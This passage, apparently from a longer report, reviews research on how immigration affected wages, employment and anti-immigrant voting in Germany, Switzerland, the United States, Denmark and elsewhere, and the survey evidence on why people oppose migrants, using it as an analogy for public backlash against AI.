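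In one of the German studies, which covered 1987 to 2001, newcomers hardly affected native workers but pushed 30 to 40 earlier immigrants out of work for every 100 newcomers who found a job. Earlier immigrants usually have the same kinds of jobs and the same difficulties with the language as newcomers, so they are the workers newcomers can most easily replace.

Caiumi and Peri (2025), in *Immigration's Effect on US Wages and Employment Redux*, reach a much more positive conclusion about the United States as a whole. They divide workers into 32 groups by education and experience and estimate how closely immigrants compete with natives in the same group. If the number of immigrants in a group rises by 10% relative to natives, natives' pay rises by about half a percent relative to immigrants' pay, so immigrants are close but not perfect substitutes for natives. They put these estimates into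 a larger version of the two-skill model and calculate that immigration from 2000 to 2023 raised the pay of natives with a high-school education or less by 2.6 to 3.4%. The average native's pay rose by 0.6 to 0.7%, and college graduates' pay did not change significantly. Natives were also slightly more likely to have a job.

The less educated gained because immigration to the United States changed after 2000. The number of less-skilled immigrants stayed flat or fell, while the number with college degrees grew. Recent American immigration is therefore a better match for AI than the Mariel boatlift, since AI also adds mostly to the supply of office and professional work. If AI had the same effects as these immigrants, it would raise the pay of builders and cleaners without hurting graduates. But native graduates neither gained nor lost because immigrants with degrees tend to do somewhat different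 work. The immigration data don't show whether AI will also leave graduates different work to do.

### Why the findings differ

Caiumi and Peri's gains and Bavaria's losses can both be true, partly because some researchers compare towns and others look at the whole country. When a town becomes less attractive, people who would have moved there go somewhere else. In Bavaria, the local population fell by 0.3% for each percentage point of Czech employment. If Dustmann and colleagues had measured the share of residents in work, as many American studies do, they would have found a job loss about a third smaller. People who stay away also look for work in other towns and can push down pay there, which narrows the gap between affected and unaffected places. Caiumi and Peri avoid this problem by studying groups of workers nationwide, but they rely on a model in which pay equals what each worker adds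 to output, which Amior and Manning dispute.

The effects also depend on how much time has passed. The Bavarian figures cover the first two or three years, while Caiumi and Peri's cover what remains after 23 years of investment, retraining and moving. Monras notes in *Local Adjustment to Immigrant-Driven Labor Supply Shocks* that studies over ten years tend to find small effects, while short-run studies find losses for at least some groups, so local economies seem to recover. Borjas's data for Miami show the same recovery by 1990. Voters may react before the recovery, and a loss that disappears within a decade can still decide two elections.

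Caiumi and Peri also find that natives moved into better-paid work that uses communication more, while Dustmann and colleagues find hardly any adults in Bavaria who did so. Both results can be true because a group such as "high-school graduates with ten years of experience" contained different people in 2000 and in 2023. The group can shift into better jobs because new members choose differently when they start out, even if the people who were in it in 2000 stay in the same kind of work. A group's average pay is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular member has reason to be angry.

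### Early signs of a loss

The most useful result for a forecast about AI is that losses fall mainly on people who do nearly the same work as the migrants. That group can be much smaller than an education level or even an occupation. Jobseekers and people over 50 may lose more than others in the same line of work. "Workers exposed to AI" is therefore too broad a category for predicting who loses, just as "less-skilled workers" was in Miami.

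The evidence from Bavaria also suggests that layoffs are a late signal and that average local pay may give no signal at all. Better measures would be the number of jobless people who find work each month, the number of vacancies firms post, and the change in the same individuals' earnings from one year to the next. Economists are already studying whether firms hire fewer young people for jobs that AI can do.

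If losses come through hiring, the people who suffer them are hard to organize. Someone a firm never hired has no colleagues or union there, and the union's members have mostly kept their jobs. Bavaria's locals got the rules tightened anyway, but they had the advantage that an unemployed builder near the border could see who was working on the building sites. People competing with software may lack that advantage, because a graduate whose applications go unanswered can't tell what, if anything, took the job.

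## What happened to votes when migrants arrived

In the Bavarian border towns, locals lost work, complained to the authorities and got the rules tightened. Switzerland opened its borders about ten years later. Support for anti-immigrant parties there grew fastest near the crossings, although researchers have found no loss of pay or work that would explain it.

### The Swiss border opens

In June 1999, Switzerland and the European Union agreed that EU citizens could live and work in Switzerland. Until then, Swiss employers who wanted to hire an Italian or a German had to give priority to residents, go through a long admission procedure and stay within annual quotas. The government relaxed these rules in stages, and from mid-2004 people from across the border could take jobs in the Swiss border region on the same terms as residents.

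Alrababah, Beerli and colleagues (2024), in *The Free Movement of People and the Success of Far-Right Parties*, compared 523 municipalities within a 15-minute drive of a border crossing with 470 municipalities 15 to 30 minutes away. Commuters can reach the nearer group more easily, but the two groups had similar politics, public spending and economies before the reform. The number of immigrant workers grew by an average of 14% more near the border than further in. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fits the data, is 7 to 20%.

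That 14% is growth in the number of immigrants, who were already numerous, not an additional 14% of the workforce. Alrababah and colleagues also report that the ratio of immigrant workers to Swiss citizens rose by 6.1 percentage points more near the border on average from 2004, and by 10.5 points more by 2016. The 14% and the 6.1 points together imply that the opening took the border municipalities from about 44 immigrant workers per 100 citizens to about 50. The count includes foreign residents, but nearly all of the extra growth appears to have come from commuters who lived across the border, like the Czechs who worked in Bavaria.

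The table shows average support for anti-immigrant parties, chiefly the Swiss People's Party (SVP), with larger municipalities counting for more.

| Drive to the border | 1999 | 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 21.9% | 30.4% | +8.5 points |
| 15 to 30 minutes | 26.4% | 28.6% | +2.2 points |

The estimated effect in 2015 is 8.5 − 2.2 = 6.3 points. Over the four federal elections from 2007 to 2019, the effect averages 6 points, with an interval of 2 to 10. That average is about a third of the support these parties had before the reform. Centrist parties lost the most. The gap was small in 2003, reached about 4 points in 2007 and was still above 5 in 2019.

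The direction of this effect is much more certain than its size. The effect falls to 2.2 points if every municipality is weighted equally, and it is 3.6 points if the comparison group is 30 to 45 minutes away. Border municipalities had also gained about 1.5 points on the others between 1995 and 1999, before anything changed, though this gain disappears with equal weighting. In referendums on immigration, border municipalities also moved against it, while they voted much like the others on unrelated questions.

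Alrababah and colleagues then looked for harms that might have angered voters. Neither pay nor employment among Swiss people fell near the border relative to areas further in. In an annual survey of the same people, residents near the border didn't report a growing risk of losing their jobs or a growing burden from housing costs, and they became slightly more satisfied with their finances. Other surveys showed no significant rise in the wish to protect Swiss traditions or in concern for law and order. Most of the newcomers spoke the local language, since the French went mainly to French-speaking cantons and the Italians to Italian-speaking ones.

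The estimate for jobs has a margin of error of about 14% either way, so it doesn't rule out a loss like the one in the Bavarian towns. The survey answers are harder to dismiss, because people who had lost work, or feared that they would, could have said so.

### Density stress

Biologists once used *density stress* to explain why large numbers of sika deer suddenly died on an overcrowded island in Chesapeake Bay. In the early 2000s, Swiss right-wing politicians began using the term, *Dichtestress* in German, for packed trains, congested roads and farmland lost to housing. A pamphlet from the Swiss People's Party (SVP) promised that if migrants left in large numbers, Swiss people would find parking spaces again and wouldn't have to wait so long at the cinema. In 2014 the party's initiative "Against Mass Immigration", which had density stress as one of its main arguments, won a national vote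 with 50.3%.

Alrababah and colleagues tested the claim about traffic with hourly car counts at 243 points on Swiss roads. Traffic increased after the border opened, but no more near the border than farther from it. Drivers near the border were right that the roads had become busier, but the comparison provides no evidence that the opening caused the increase.

The slogan let people oppose immigration without claiming that anyone had lost a job and without being openly xenophobic, and their opponents had no reply ready. It also reminded voters of full trains, which they may ride twice a day.

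In political science, a *political entrepreneur* is a politician or party that gains votes by raising an issue others neglect. James Schwarzenbach was an early example in Switzerland. In 1970 he launched a popular initiative against "over-foreignization", which did better than expected. He compared himself to the sorcerer's apprentice in Goethe's poem, who summons spirits and then can't get rid of them, but wrote that he wanted to keep his spirits and multiply them.

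Alrababah and colleagues think that politicians like these used the arrival of commuters to win votes. They build on the political scientist Daniel Hopkins's argument that hostility grows when a sudden local rise in the number of immigrants coincides with prominent national talk of immigrants as a threat. If they are right, we would expect politicians to concentrate on places with many new arrivals, and the most persuadable voters to react most strongly.

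Ticino, Switzerland's Italian-speaking canton, had the largest rise in foreign workers of any canton relative to its size. Members of its parliament sponsored 267 bills related to immigration between 1992 and 2021. After Switzerland opened its border to more foreign workers, the share of such bills rose by about 1 percentage point more among members from border municipalities than among members from farther from the border, and far-right parties accounted for the difference.

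The political scientist John Zaller's work predicts that people with a middling interest in politics are the most likely to change their views when they hear a new argument. People who ignore politics rarely hear it, and people who follow politics closely have already made up their minds. In Ticino, people with a middling interest in politics became more opposed to equal opportunities for foreigners after the border opened, while the other two groups hardly changed. But each group contained only about 300 people, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

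This explanation rests largely on the absence of the ordinary motives from the data, though politicians were also active in the places it predicts, and the pattern among voters fits it. But members of parliament may have been following their voters, and newspaper coverage of overcrowding began to grow only in the late 2000s, when the border municipalities had already shifted by about 4 points. Older rhetoric about foreigners, or a grievance that the surveys didn't ask about, may have started the change.

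The Swiss case shows that opposition can grow where nobody has measurably lost pay or work, so a forecast about AI may not need the second of the four links from arrival to backlash. In that case, it matters more whether a party takes up the issue. AI doesn't crowd trains, so a party campaigning against it would have to blame it for some other everyday annoyance.

### American cities, 1910 to 1930

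More than 30 million Europeans moved to the United States between 1850 and 1915. Most came from Britain, Germany and Scandinavia until the 1890s, after which a growing share came from southern and eastern Europe. The First World War interrupted this migration, and in 1921 and 1924 Congress passed laws that nearly closed the country to the newer groups.

*Gifts of the Immigrants, Woes of the Natives* (Tabellini 2019) used these interruptions to study 180 cities, with a shift-share design based on each city's mix of nationalities in 1900. After 1924, a city that had many Italians in 1900 lost most of its new arrivals, while a city that had many Swedes lost far fewer, regardless of local economic conditions.

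Native-born men in these cities benefited from the immigrants' arrival. The share of them in work rose by 1.4 percentage points where recent European immigrants' share of the population was 5 points higher. Factories expanded, and natives moved into better-paid occupations, some of which employers closed to immigrants. Even in the occupations where immigrants competed most, natives were no more likely to be unemployed.

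But the same 5-point rise cut property-tax rates by 7.5% and public spending per resident by 5%, with the deepest cuts in schools, sewers and garbage collection. It also lowered the Democrats' share of the presidential vote by about 2 points. Most naturalized immigrants supported the Democrats, whose congressmen were much more likely than Republicans to vote against restricting immigration. According to Tabellini, a representative whose city had a 5-point larger rise in immigration was about 10 points more likely to vote for the 1924 law.

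Tabellini has a good test of whether competition for work caused the reaction. Protestant immigrants had much the same effect on natives' employment as Catholic and Jewish immigrants, so if fear for jobs had been the reason, cities should have reacted to all of them alike. But only Catholic and Jewish immigrants led to lower taxes and spending, more conservative representatives and more votes for the 1924 immigration law.

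The evidence on jobs is stronger than the evidence on pay. The census didn't record wages before 1940, so Tabellini assigned each man the typical 1950 income of his occupation. This measure can't detect a fall in bricklayers' pay, though it does detect bricklayers becoming foremen. Manufacturing wages, which he could measure only for immigrants and natives together, didn't fall significantly. He also accepts that a small group of people could have lost out and organized without their losses showing up in the averages.

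In 1994 the economist Claudia Goldin argued that fear of unemployment was the main motive for the restrictions, because large inflows coincided with recessions in 1907, 1913–14 and 1919. Her explanation is compatible with Tabellini's, since a recession may affect when people become hostile to immigrants, while religion and origin determine which immigrants they are hostile to.

A forecaster who watched only for an anti-immigrant party would have seen little backlash in these cities' local politics from 1910 to 1930, because part of the reaction was a lower property-tax rate.

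### What skills the newcomers had

Between 1990 and 2016, American voters' reactions to immigration depended on the immigrants' education. Mayda, Peri and Steingress (2022), in *The Political Impact of Immigration*, found that low-skilled arrivals raised the Republican vote in counties and high-skilled arrivals lowered it. The Republican Party was the more restrictive of the two main parties on immigration.

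Mayda described the size of the effects in *Immigration politics* (2022), an interview published by the American Economic Association. In the study, immigrants without a high-school diploma counted as low-skilled, and those with more education counted as high-skilled. When low-skilled immigrants' share of a county's population rose by one percentage point, the Republican vote rose by more than four points. When the high-skilled share rose by one point, the Republican vote fell by about one and a half points.

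By this estimate, if a county's low-skilled immigrant share rose by 1 point and its high-skilled immigrant share rose by 3, the two effects would nearly cancel out. A county that received the same number of immigrants in the opposite proportions would swing by more than 10 points toward the Republicans. The total number of immigrants is therefore a poor guide to the vote. In Mayda and colleagues' earlier version of the study, covering 1990 to 2010, immigration on the whole reduced the Republican vote because so many of the immigrants had been to college.

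Most of this effect came from existing citizens changing their votes. Naturalized immigrants made up too small a part of the electorate to explain it, and the pattern was the same whatever country the newcomers came from.

Low-skilled arrivals raised the Republican vote most where many residents had little education, and more in rural counties than in cities. In ProMarket, a blog about economics and politics, Mayda and colleagues estimated a rise of about three points in the counties with the least educated residents and none in those with the most educated. Mayda thinks voters in the least educated counties feel that they compete with the newcomers, although most economists find little sign that this competition hurts them. The voters' concern may still be justified, because averages can hide losses to a narrow group, as the previous section explains.

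The size of the effects is uncertain. The earlier version estimated both at roughly one point, in opposite directions, and the estimate for low-skilled arrivals has since grown about fourfold. Mayda and colleagues calculate that if immigration of both kinds had grown half as fast after 1990, the Democrats would have won seven more states in the 2016 presidential election, including Florida, Pennsylvania and Texas. That calculation adds up county effects and assumes the campaign would otherwise have been the same, which seems unlikely given how much of it was about immigration.

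Austria shows a similar split. The Freedom Party, under Jörg Haider, rose from less than 5% of the vote in the early 1980s to 27% by the end of the 1990s. In *Immigration and Voting for the Far Right*, Halla, Wagner and Zweimüller found that the party gained more in communities that received more immigrants. In an earlier version, they found that low- and medium-skilled immigrants produced this effect, while high-skilled immigrants had no effect or even reduced the party's vote. They conclude that voters worried about the labor market, among other things.

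The American result seems to contradict Tabellini, who found that religion mattered a great deal. But in the cities he studied, immigrants from southern and eastern Europe, many of them Catholic or Jewish, were also far less literate than those from Britain or Scandinavia. Voters who seemed to be reacting to religion may partly have been reacting to schooling or poverty.

AI that writes, translates and programs has more in common with immigrants who have degrees than with those who left school early. If voters react to it as they did to graduate immigrants, opponents of AI will gain few votes. Two differences weaken this prediction. High-skilled immigrants pay taxes and spend their salaries locally, and voters seem to see them as a gain for their area, while the revenue from AI may go to another state or country. Immigrants with degrees also arrived in limited numbers and hardly hurt native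 graduates' pay, so the evidence from American counties doesn't show how graduates vote when they face serious competition.

### Cities, small towns and contact

From 1986 to 1998, the Danish government assigned refugees to municipalities almost at random, so refugees could not choose the friendlier ones. Dustmann, Vasiljeva and Damm (2018), in *Refugee Migration and Electoral Outcomes*, compared election results in municipalities that received different numbers of refugees. In all but the most urban municipalities, a larger share of refugees raised the vote for anti-immigration parties. The working paper of the same title also reports that centre-right parties gained votes and the centre-left lost them. In the largest cities, the effect on anti-immigration parties was, if anything, the opposite.

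Damm told Ulvgraven (2019), of Aarhus University, that the arrival of refugees itself moved voters to the right compared with the previous election.

In Switzerland, the effect was much larger when big municipalities were given more weight, which suggests that the shift was stronger in places like Geneva and Basel than in villages. This makes it hard to conclude that cities are generally tolerant and small places hostile. A Danish city that took in refugees probably differed from a Danish village in several ways besides size, including how many foreigners already lived there and how easily newcomers could find work.

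The contact residents had with the newcomers may matter more than the size of the place. According to the *contact hypothesis*, people become less prejudiced when they deal with members of another group in person. Together, two studies of the 2015 refugee crisis fit this idea.

Andreas Steinmayr studied the September 2015 state election in Upper Austria. The Freedom Party doubled its share of the vote, but it gained less in municipalities that were housing asylum seekers. Municipalities friendlier to asylum seekers might have been quicker to volunteer, so Steinmayr estimated the effect of hosting using whether a municipality already had buildings suitable for housing groups, which had little to do with local opinion. Near the German border, where refugees only passed through, the party did better than elsewhere.

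Elias Dinas and three colleagues studied Greek islands in the same month. Enormous numbers of refugees landed on islands close to the Turkish coast and then left for the mainland, while few landed on islands slightly further away. Golden Dawn, a neo-Nazi party, gained about 2 points more on the islands where refugees landed, which is a lot for a party with around 5% of the vote. The islanders saw the crisis without getting to know the refugees, whereas many Upper Austrians had months to meet refugees living nearby.

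The Upper Austrian result has limits. Residents who housed refugees often had help from volunteers and only a modest number to accommodate, and the party still won many more votes there than at the previous election. In Denmark, refugees settled in small municipalities for years and the vote still moved right, so living near newcomers does not by itself prevent a backlash. In Italy, Campo, Giunti and Mendola also found that sending refugees to reception centers around the country helped right-wing populists.

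AI could produce both kinds of experience. A nurse who uses a program every day to write up her notes has something like contact, while a man who reads about mass layoffs is closer to the islanders. Contact presumably works because people find that the strangers are much like themselves. The nurse may not find that the program is like her, and she might also discover how much of her own job it can do.

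### Twenty studies taken together

Results vary enough between countries that someone could support almost any forecast by picking the right one. In *Local Immigration and Support for Anti-Immigration Parties*, Cools, Finseraas and Rogeberg reduced this problem by collecting every study they could find whose design could separate cause from coincidence. They found 20 studies of European countries, with 31 main estimates of how much the vote for anti-immigration parties changes when immigrants' share of the local population rises by one percentage point.

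The plain average is 0.57 points. The average is about 0.4 under a standard method that gives more weight to precise studies and allows the true effect to vary between places. An effect of that size would matter a great deal in a town where the share of immigrants rises by ten points.

Cools and colleagues don't believe these averages, because the least precise studies report the largest effects. Suppose immigration had no effect on votes, and 100 teams studied it with data so noisy that an estimate had to exceed 1 point to be statistically significant. Two or three teams would get such a result by luck. If only they published, readers would conclude that one more point of immigrants adds more than a point to the vote. Teams with ten times the precision would need an estimate of only 0.1, so their lucky results would be smaller. Published work would then look much like the 31 estimates, of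 which 24 were significant and none was significantly negative.

To correct for this, Cools and colleagues built a model in which significant results in the expected direction are more likely to be published, and they estimated from the data how much more likely. The average effect then falls close to zero, and the top of its plausible range is about 0.3, below the 0.4 that the standard method gives. With only 31 estimates, the result also depends somewhat on their starting assumptions, including that the average effect probably lies within a point of zero.

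Cools and colleagues tested a more flattering explanation, that researchers who expect a large effect may stop at a rough estimate, while those who expect a small one gather more data. They found that for this to be true, researchers would have had to predict their own results almost perfectly, which is hard to believe.

The average effect is near zero, but effects in particular places could still be large. Under the corrected model, the effect in a given setting has a 50% chance of lying between −0.3 and 0.35 and a 95% chance of lying between −1.1 and 1. If immigrants' share of a town's population rose by 5 points, the 95% range would run from a 5.5-point fall in support for anti-immigration parties to a 5-point rise.

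The Swiss estimate is near the top of the range. The vote rose 6 points after a 6-point rise in immigrant workers per 100 citizens, a ratio of about one. The versions with smaller vote effects give ratios of roughly 0.5 to 0.6. The comparison is only rough because the Swiss study measures immigration differently and appeared after the review. The Danish estimate in the review is 1.58, well outside the range, so it is probably either an unusual case or partly due to chance. Estimates also depend on the method used. For France, the review lists estimates of 0.42 and 2.36 from the same study, and the larger one comes from a method that tries to correct for immigrants choosing where to live.

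The spread around zero also implies that immigration should reduce the anti-immigration vote in some places, and some studies outside the review have found this. Cools and colleagues covered only European parties, so they didn't include the American finding on high-skilled immigrants. They left out Steinmayr's study because it recorded only whether a municipality housed migrants and gave no number they could compare with the others.

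So the large results and the negligible average can both be right. Local immigration has little effect on votes in a typical place but a large effect in a few, and journals are more likely to publish studies of those few. Cools and colleagues suggest that the effect depends partly on whether the media or politicians have made immigration an issue, and Alrababah and colleagues argue something similar about the SVP. This makes it risky to apply an effect measured in one country to another, and riskier still to use it to predict backlash to AI.

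All 20 studies compare places within one country, so they can miss an effect that is the same everywhere. If an anti-immigration party rose from 5% to 20% in every town after a year of television reports about refugees, whether the town had a thousand refugees or none, a study would correctly find that local immigration had no effect, although immigration had quadrupled the party's vote. Something like this may have happened in Austria, where the number of immigrants moving into a community explains only about a tenth of the regional variation in how much the Freedom Party's vote changed.

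This distinction matters even more for AI. A new model becomes available everywhere on the same day, and people in towns with no exposed jobs see the same news as people in towns full of them. Comparing places could therefore show no connection between AI exposure and votes even if AI had changed the outcome of an election. It would also do little to help a forecaster locate the opposition, since the voters who mind most may live nowhere near the exposed jobs.

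## Why people oppose migrants: surveys and experiments

Election results show that votes shifted when migrants arrived, but not why. Near the Swiss border, anti-immigrant parties gained support although residents reported no greater risk of losing their jobs. Researchers have to ask people for their reasons, and much of this research is about whether people object to migrants who could take their own jobs. If they do, the jobs that AI can do roughly predict who will oppose it. If they don't, much of the opposition may come from people whose jobs are safe.

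### Testing the fear of competition

The *labor-competition hypothesis* starts from the two-skill model, in which migrants lower the pay of workers at their own skill level and raise the pay of others. If natives understand this and care mostly about their own pay, low-skilled natives will oppose low-skilled migrants and welcome skilled ones, and skilled natives will do the reverse.

Early surveys seemed to support the idea that people oppose migrants who compete with them for work. In 2001 Kenneth Scheve and Matthew Slaughter found that Americans with less education were more opposed to immigration, and took this as a sign that less educated Americans feared competition from low-skilled migrants. But the surveys they used asked about immigrants in general, so they had to assume that respondents had low-skilled migrants in mind. More educated people also tend to be more tolerant of other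 ethnic groups and to value cultural diversity more, which would produce the same pattern.

In the winter of 2007–08, Hainmueller and Hiscox (2010), in *Attitudes toward Highly Skilled and Low-skilled Immigration*, asked 1,601 Americans whether the country should allow more immigrants to come and live there. A random half were asked about "highly skilled" immigrants and the other half about "low-skilled" ones. More than 60% of those asked about low-skilled immigrants opposed an increase, compared with about 40% of those asked about highly skilled immigrants.

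A national sample contains few people from any one industry, so *Do concerns about labor market competition shape attitudes toward immigration?* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Margalit, 2015) surveyed about 4,000 native-born workers in 12 American industries, from nursing homes to chemical plants, in 2010 and 2011. The table shows the share of people in each survey who wanted more immigrants of each kind. The figures for the 12 industries are for a typical worker, adjusted for age, income and other characteristics.

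| Respondents | Want more low-skilled immigrants | Want more highly skilled immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| National sample, did not finish high school | 7% | 29% |
| National sample, bachelor's degree or higher | 31% | over 50% |
| 12 industries, high school or less | 9% | 16% |
| 12 industries, graduate degree | 32% | 53% |

The least educated respondents preferred skilled immigrants, as the hypothesis predicts. It also predicts that the most educated would prefer low-skilled immigrants, but they preferred skilled ones by about 20 points. Hainmueller and Hiscox found similar results among people outside the labor force, who had no job to protect. Hainmueller and colleagues found much the same pattern of opinion in industries that employ many immigrants and in those that employ few, and in industries whose workers thought they could easily find an equally good job elsewhere and in those whose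 workers didn't.

Self-interest could also lead richer people to oppose low-skilled immigration if they expect their taxes to pay for migrants' use of public services. But Hainmueller and Hiscox found that rich and poor were equally opposed to it. In states with generous public services and many immigrants, the poor were more opposed than elsewhere and the rich were less opposed. The researchers suggest that poorer residents worried about having to share those services, a form of self-interest unrelated to jobs.

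Answering a survey has no consequences for the respondent, so people may express different views when they have to act. To test this, Hainmueller and colleagues offered to email each respondent's view of proposed immigration limits to Congress, with the respondent's name and city. Their 2011 draft reports that 34% accepted and that 68% of those wanted restrictions, so about 23% of the whole sample wrote in favor of restrictions and 11% wrote against them. The messages varied with education in the same way as the survey answers. Sending an email still differs from voting, because a voter has to weigh immigration against everything else on the ballot.

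Another possible explanation for these results is that graduates welcomed skilled immigrants because they judged, correctly, that these immigrants were no threat to them. Hainmueller and colleagues considered this in 2011 and thought it unlikely, since skilled immigrants usually speak good English and so can do the same work as native graduates. Caiumi and Peri have since calculated that immigration after 2000 had little effect on American graduates' pay, which makes the explanation more plausible. If it is right, the experiments show that people don't fear competition that hardly exists, and they are weak evidence of how people behave when the competition is real.

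### Concern for the country

*Public Attitudes Toward Immigration* (Hainmueller and Hopkins, 2014) reviewed about 100 studies from more than two dozen countries and found little evidence that people form their views on immigration mainly from its effect on their own finances. *Sociotropic concern*, which is worry about the effect on the country or community, explained their views much better. This concern can be economic, as when someone with a secure job thinks that migrants are bad for the nation's economy, but most of the studies found that cultural worries mattered more.

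One study in the review, based on a 2002 survey of European countries, found that concern about the country's culture and social life was two to five times as important as concern about wages and taxes. It also accounted for most of the difference in opinion between more and less educated people. In a Dutch experiment, people were more opposed to immigrants described as not fitting in culturally than to immigrants described as not fitting in economically.

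*The Hidden American Immigration Consensus* (Hainmueller and Hopkins, 2012) found that Americans viewed educated immigrants in high-status jobs favorably. They had unfavorable views of immigrants who had no plans to work, had entered without authorization, came from Iraq or didn't speak English. These preferences hardly varied with the respondents' own education, party or position in the labor market. This may explain why American counties reacted so differently to skilled and low-skilled arrivals in Mayda and colleagues' study. Since voters of every kind prefer skilled immigrants, the difference could appear even if nobody felt that their own job was at risk.

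The sociotropic account mostly explains one opinion by another. A man who dislikes immigrants may for that reason tell an interviewer that they harm the economy, and a survey taken on one day can't show which opinion came first. The labor-competition hypothesis avoids this problem because it uses facts such as a person's occupation, which an opinion about migrants is unlikely to change. Hainmueller and Hopkins accept that many tests of cultural concern have the same problem, and they also note that researchers have rarely studied how opinions on immigration affect policy.

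Residents of some Swiss municipalities voted on individual citizenship applications, and according to the review they were much more likely to reject applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia than applicants from elsewhere in Europe. The difference widened sharply in the 1990s, when those groups were growing and the Swiss People's Party began to campaign on the issue. The result resembles what people say in surveys and suggests that a party can strengthen an existing preference.

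Dražanová, Gonnot and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding differences in attitudes to immigration*, combined 1,185 estimates from articles published between 2009 and 2019. They found that education and age had the most consistent links with opinion, with older and less educated people more hostile to immigration. They attribute the age difference to when people grew up, because views of immigration change little over adult life. If so, the age pattern may not carry over to AI, since nobody now over 50 grew up with it.

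### Programmers and H-1B visas

In *Are American Workers Economically Threatened by Immigrants?*, Malhotra, Margalit and Mo (2014) looked at a much smaller group and found clear opposition from direct competitors. Their survey asked about H-1B visas for skilled foreigners. About half of the recent visa holders worked in computing, and 52% were born in India.

This combination lets researchers separate fear of losing a job from dislike of foreigners. Most studies of the United States concern migrants from Latin America, and the low-paid workers who compete with them are also the people most likely to feel culturally threatened. H-1B visa holders compete with well-paid programmers and engineers, who tend to be less hostile to foreigners than other Americans are. Less educated Americans tend to be more hostile, but they do not compete with Indian programmers for jobs.

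In 2009, Neil Malhotra of Stanford Graduate School of Business and his colleagues surveyed 1,134 people online over three weeks, in 75 counties with many information-technology workers (Malhotra 2013). Respondents said whether the country should increase, decrease or keep the number of H-1B visas, and how confident they were of keeping their own job over the next three years.

High-technology workers were 11 percentage points more likely than similar people in other sectors to want fewer visas. The difference was still 10 points among people who expressed no cultural worry about immigrants. More than three-quarters of the high-technology workers who feared for their jobs wanted fewer visas, compared with less than half of white-collar workers in other sectors. High-technology workers were no more opposed than others to Indian immigration in general, so they seem to have objected to people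 competing for their jobs, most of whom were Indian.

This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment because people choose their occupations, and programmers may differ from other professionals in ways the survey didn't measure. The result for Indian immigration in general makes it hard to attribute the difference to prejudice, but programmers probably know more about the visa and may have had firmer opinions on it for that reason.

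Malhotra and colleagues reconcile their result with the earlier ones by distinguishing how common a threat is from how strongly it affects those who face it. Nurses might not mind visas for computer scientists, but could well object to a plan to bring in nurses from the Philippines. A national survey mixes those nurses with everyone else. According to Hainmueller and Hopkins, high-technology workers are less than 5% of the American labor force. Even at 5%, an 11-point difference within the group changes opinion in the whole labor force by only about half a point. A poll of 1,000 workers would include about 50 of them, too few to measure their opinion to within less than about 14 points either way, so it would probably miss the difference.

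Question wording also matters. An American programmer asked about "highly skilled immigrants" may picture a surgeon or a physicist and have no objection. In their 2011 draft, Hainmueller and colleagues agreed that people would recognize their competitors more easily if researchers asked about specific occupations. They kept to broad categories because politicians do the same. None of the 32 immigration bills Congress voted on between 2000 and 2010 mentioned a particular occupation or industry.

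Malhotra and colleagues concluded that broad immigration debates would center on culture, while narrow ones, like the debate over H-1B visas, would be contests between interest groups. In 2013 the Stanford article suggested that the findings could make Washington less nervous about granting more visas, since so few people objected. Instead, in 2025 the government imposed a $100,000 charge on each foreign worker entering on an H-1B visa. Its only public economic justification was an estimate that these workers earn less than Americans, according to Clemens (2026), in *Immigrant-Native Wage Gaps and Immigration Tariffs*. A complaint specific to one kind of worker can evidently become national policy, though this doesn't show that programmers' opposition caused the charge.

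Other researchers have found traces of the same fear by defining the people at risk more carefully. Dražanová and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sergi Pardos-Prado and Carla Xena, which found that people whose skills were hard to use in another industry were more opposed to immigration, whatever their education. Another study in their review found that Europeans in growing industries were more favorable to immigration, but only by about half a percentage point for a typical difference in growth.

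Malhotra and colleagues chose the case in which they were most likely to find an effect, so they regard the 11 points as an upper limit for immigration. It may not be an upper limit for AI, because the law caps the number of H-1B visas but not the number of programmers who can face competition from software. If 40% of workers faced a competitor that they recognized as clearly as programmers recognized visa holders, and reacted in the same way, opinion in the whole workforce would move by 4.4 points instead of half a point, enough to show up in an ordinary poll.

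### Wrong numbers

People can also react to imagined competition or change. For *Immigration and Redistribution*, Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva (2023) surveyed people in six countries. Respondents in every country greatly overestimated the number of immigrants and had mistaken ideas about who the immigrants were. In the research that Hainmueller and Hopkins reviewed, most Europeans thought their country took in more immigrants than others did, and the more they overestimated the number, the more they opposed immigration.

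Alesina and colleagues told some respondents the true number of immigrants and where they came from, then measured support for redistribution, meaning taxes and benefits that move money from richer to poorer people. The correct figures made no difference. A story about a hard-working immigrant did somewhat more to raise support, but not enough to offset the drop caused by simply getting people to think about immigration.

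The experiment measured views on redistribution, so it doesn't prove that giving people correct figures leaves their views on immigration unchanged. Its results do fit what happened in American cities before 1930, where immigration led to lower taxes and less public spending. The strongest predictor of low support for redistribution was a belief that immigrants were poor and likely to take advantage of the welfare system. That belief has no obvious equivalent for AI, because the people claiming benefits would be neighbors who lost their jobs to software.

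The failure of statistics to change opinions is more likely to carry over to AI. If beliefs about immigrants depend more on stories than on statistics, as Alesina and colleagues suggest, reassuring government employment data may do little to calm people who have heard about workers replaced by AI, such as Katherine and her three colleagues at the clinic.

### Migrants who fill vacancies

People may prefer a migrant doctor to a migrant shop assistant because the doctor is more educated or because hospitals are short of doctors. In *Who Gets In?*, Kawakami, Scotto and colleagues tried to separate skill from usefulness with a *conjoint experiment*, which varies several characteristics of imaginary people at random to measure how much each one matters. In June 2023 they showed 646 people in England and 1,501 in Japan a series of imaginary migrants who varied in age, sex, country of origin, length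 of stay and occupation, and asked whether each should get a work visa.

Some of the occupations were short of workers, including skilled jobs (doctor, computer programmer) and less skilled ones (fruit picker, home care worker). Others were not, again including skilled jobs (lawyer, office manager) and less skilled ones (shop assistant, telemarketer). In both countries, respondents granted visas to nearly 70% of the migrants in occupations that were short of workers. For the other occupations, the share was about 60% in Japan and between 50 and 55% in England. Respondents granted visas to fruit pickers and care workers at least as often as to lawyers and office managers. The ranking of occupations was much the same among respondents on the left and the right, and among those with and without degrees.

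This supports the sociotropic account, because most respondents had no personal stake in whether farms could find pickers. But Kawakami and colleagues used official shortage lists and news reports to decide which jobs were in demand, and didn't tell respondents which ones were. The jobs also differ in other ways, and some people may have turned down the telemarketer because they dislike sales calls.

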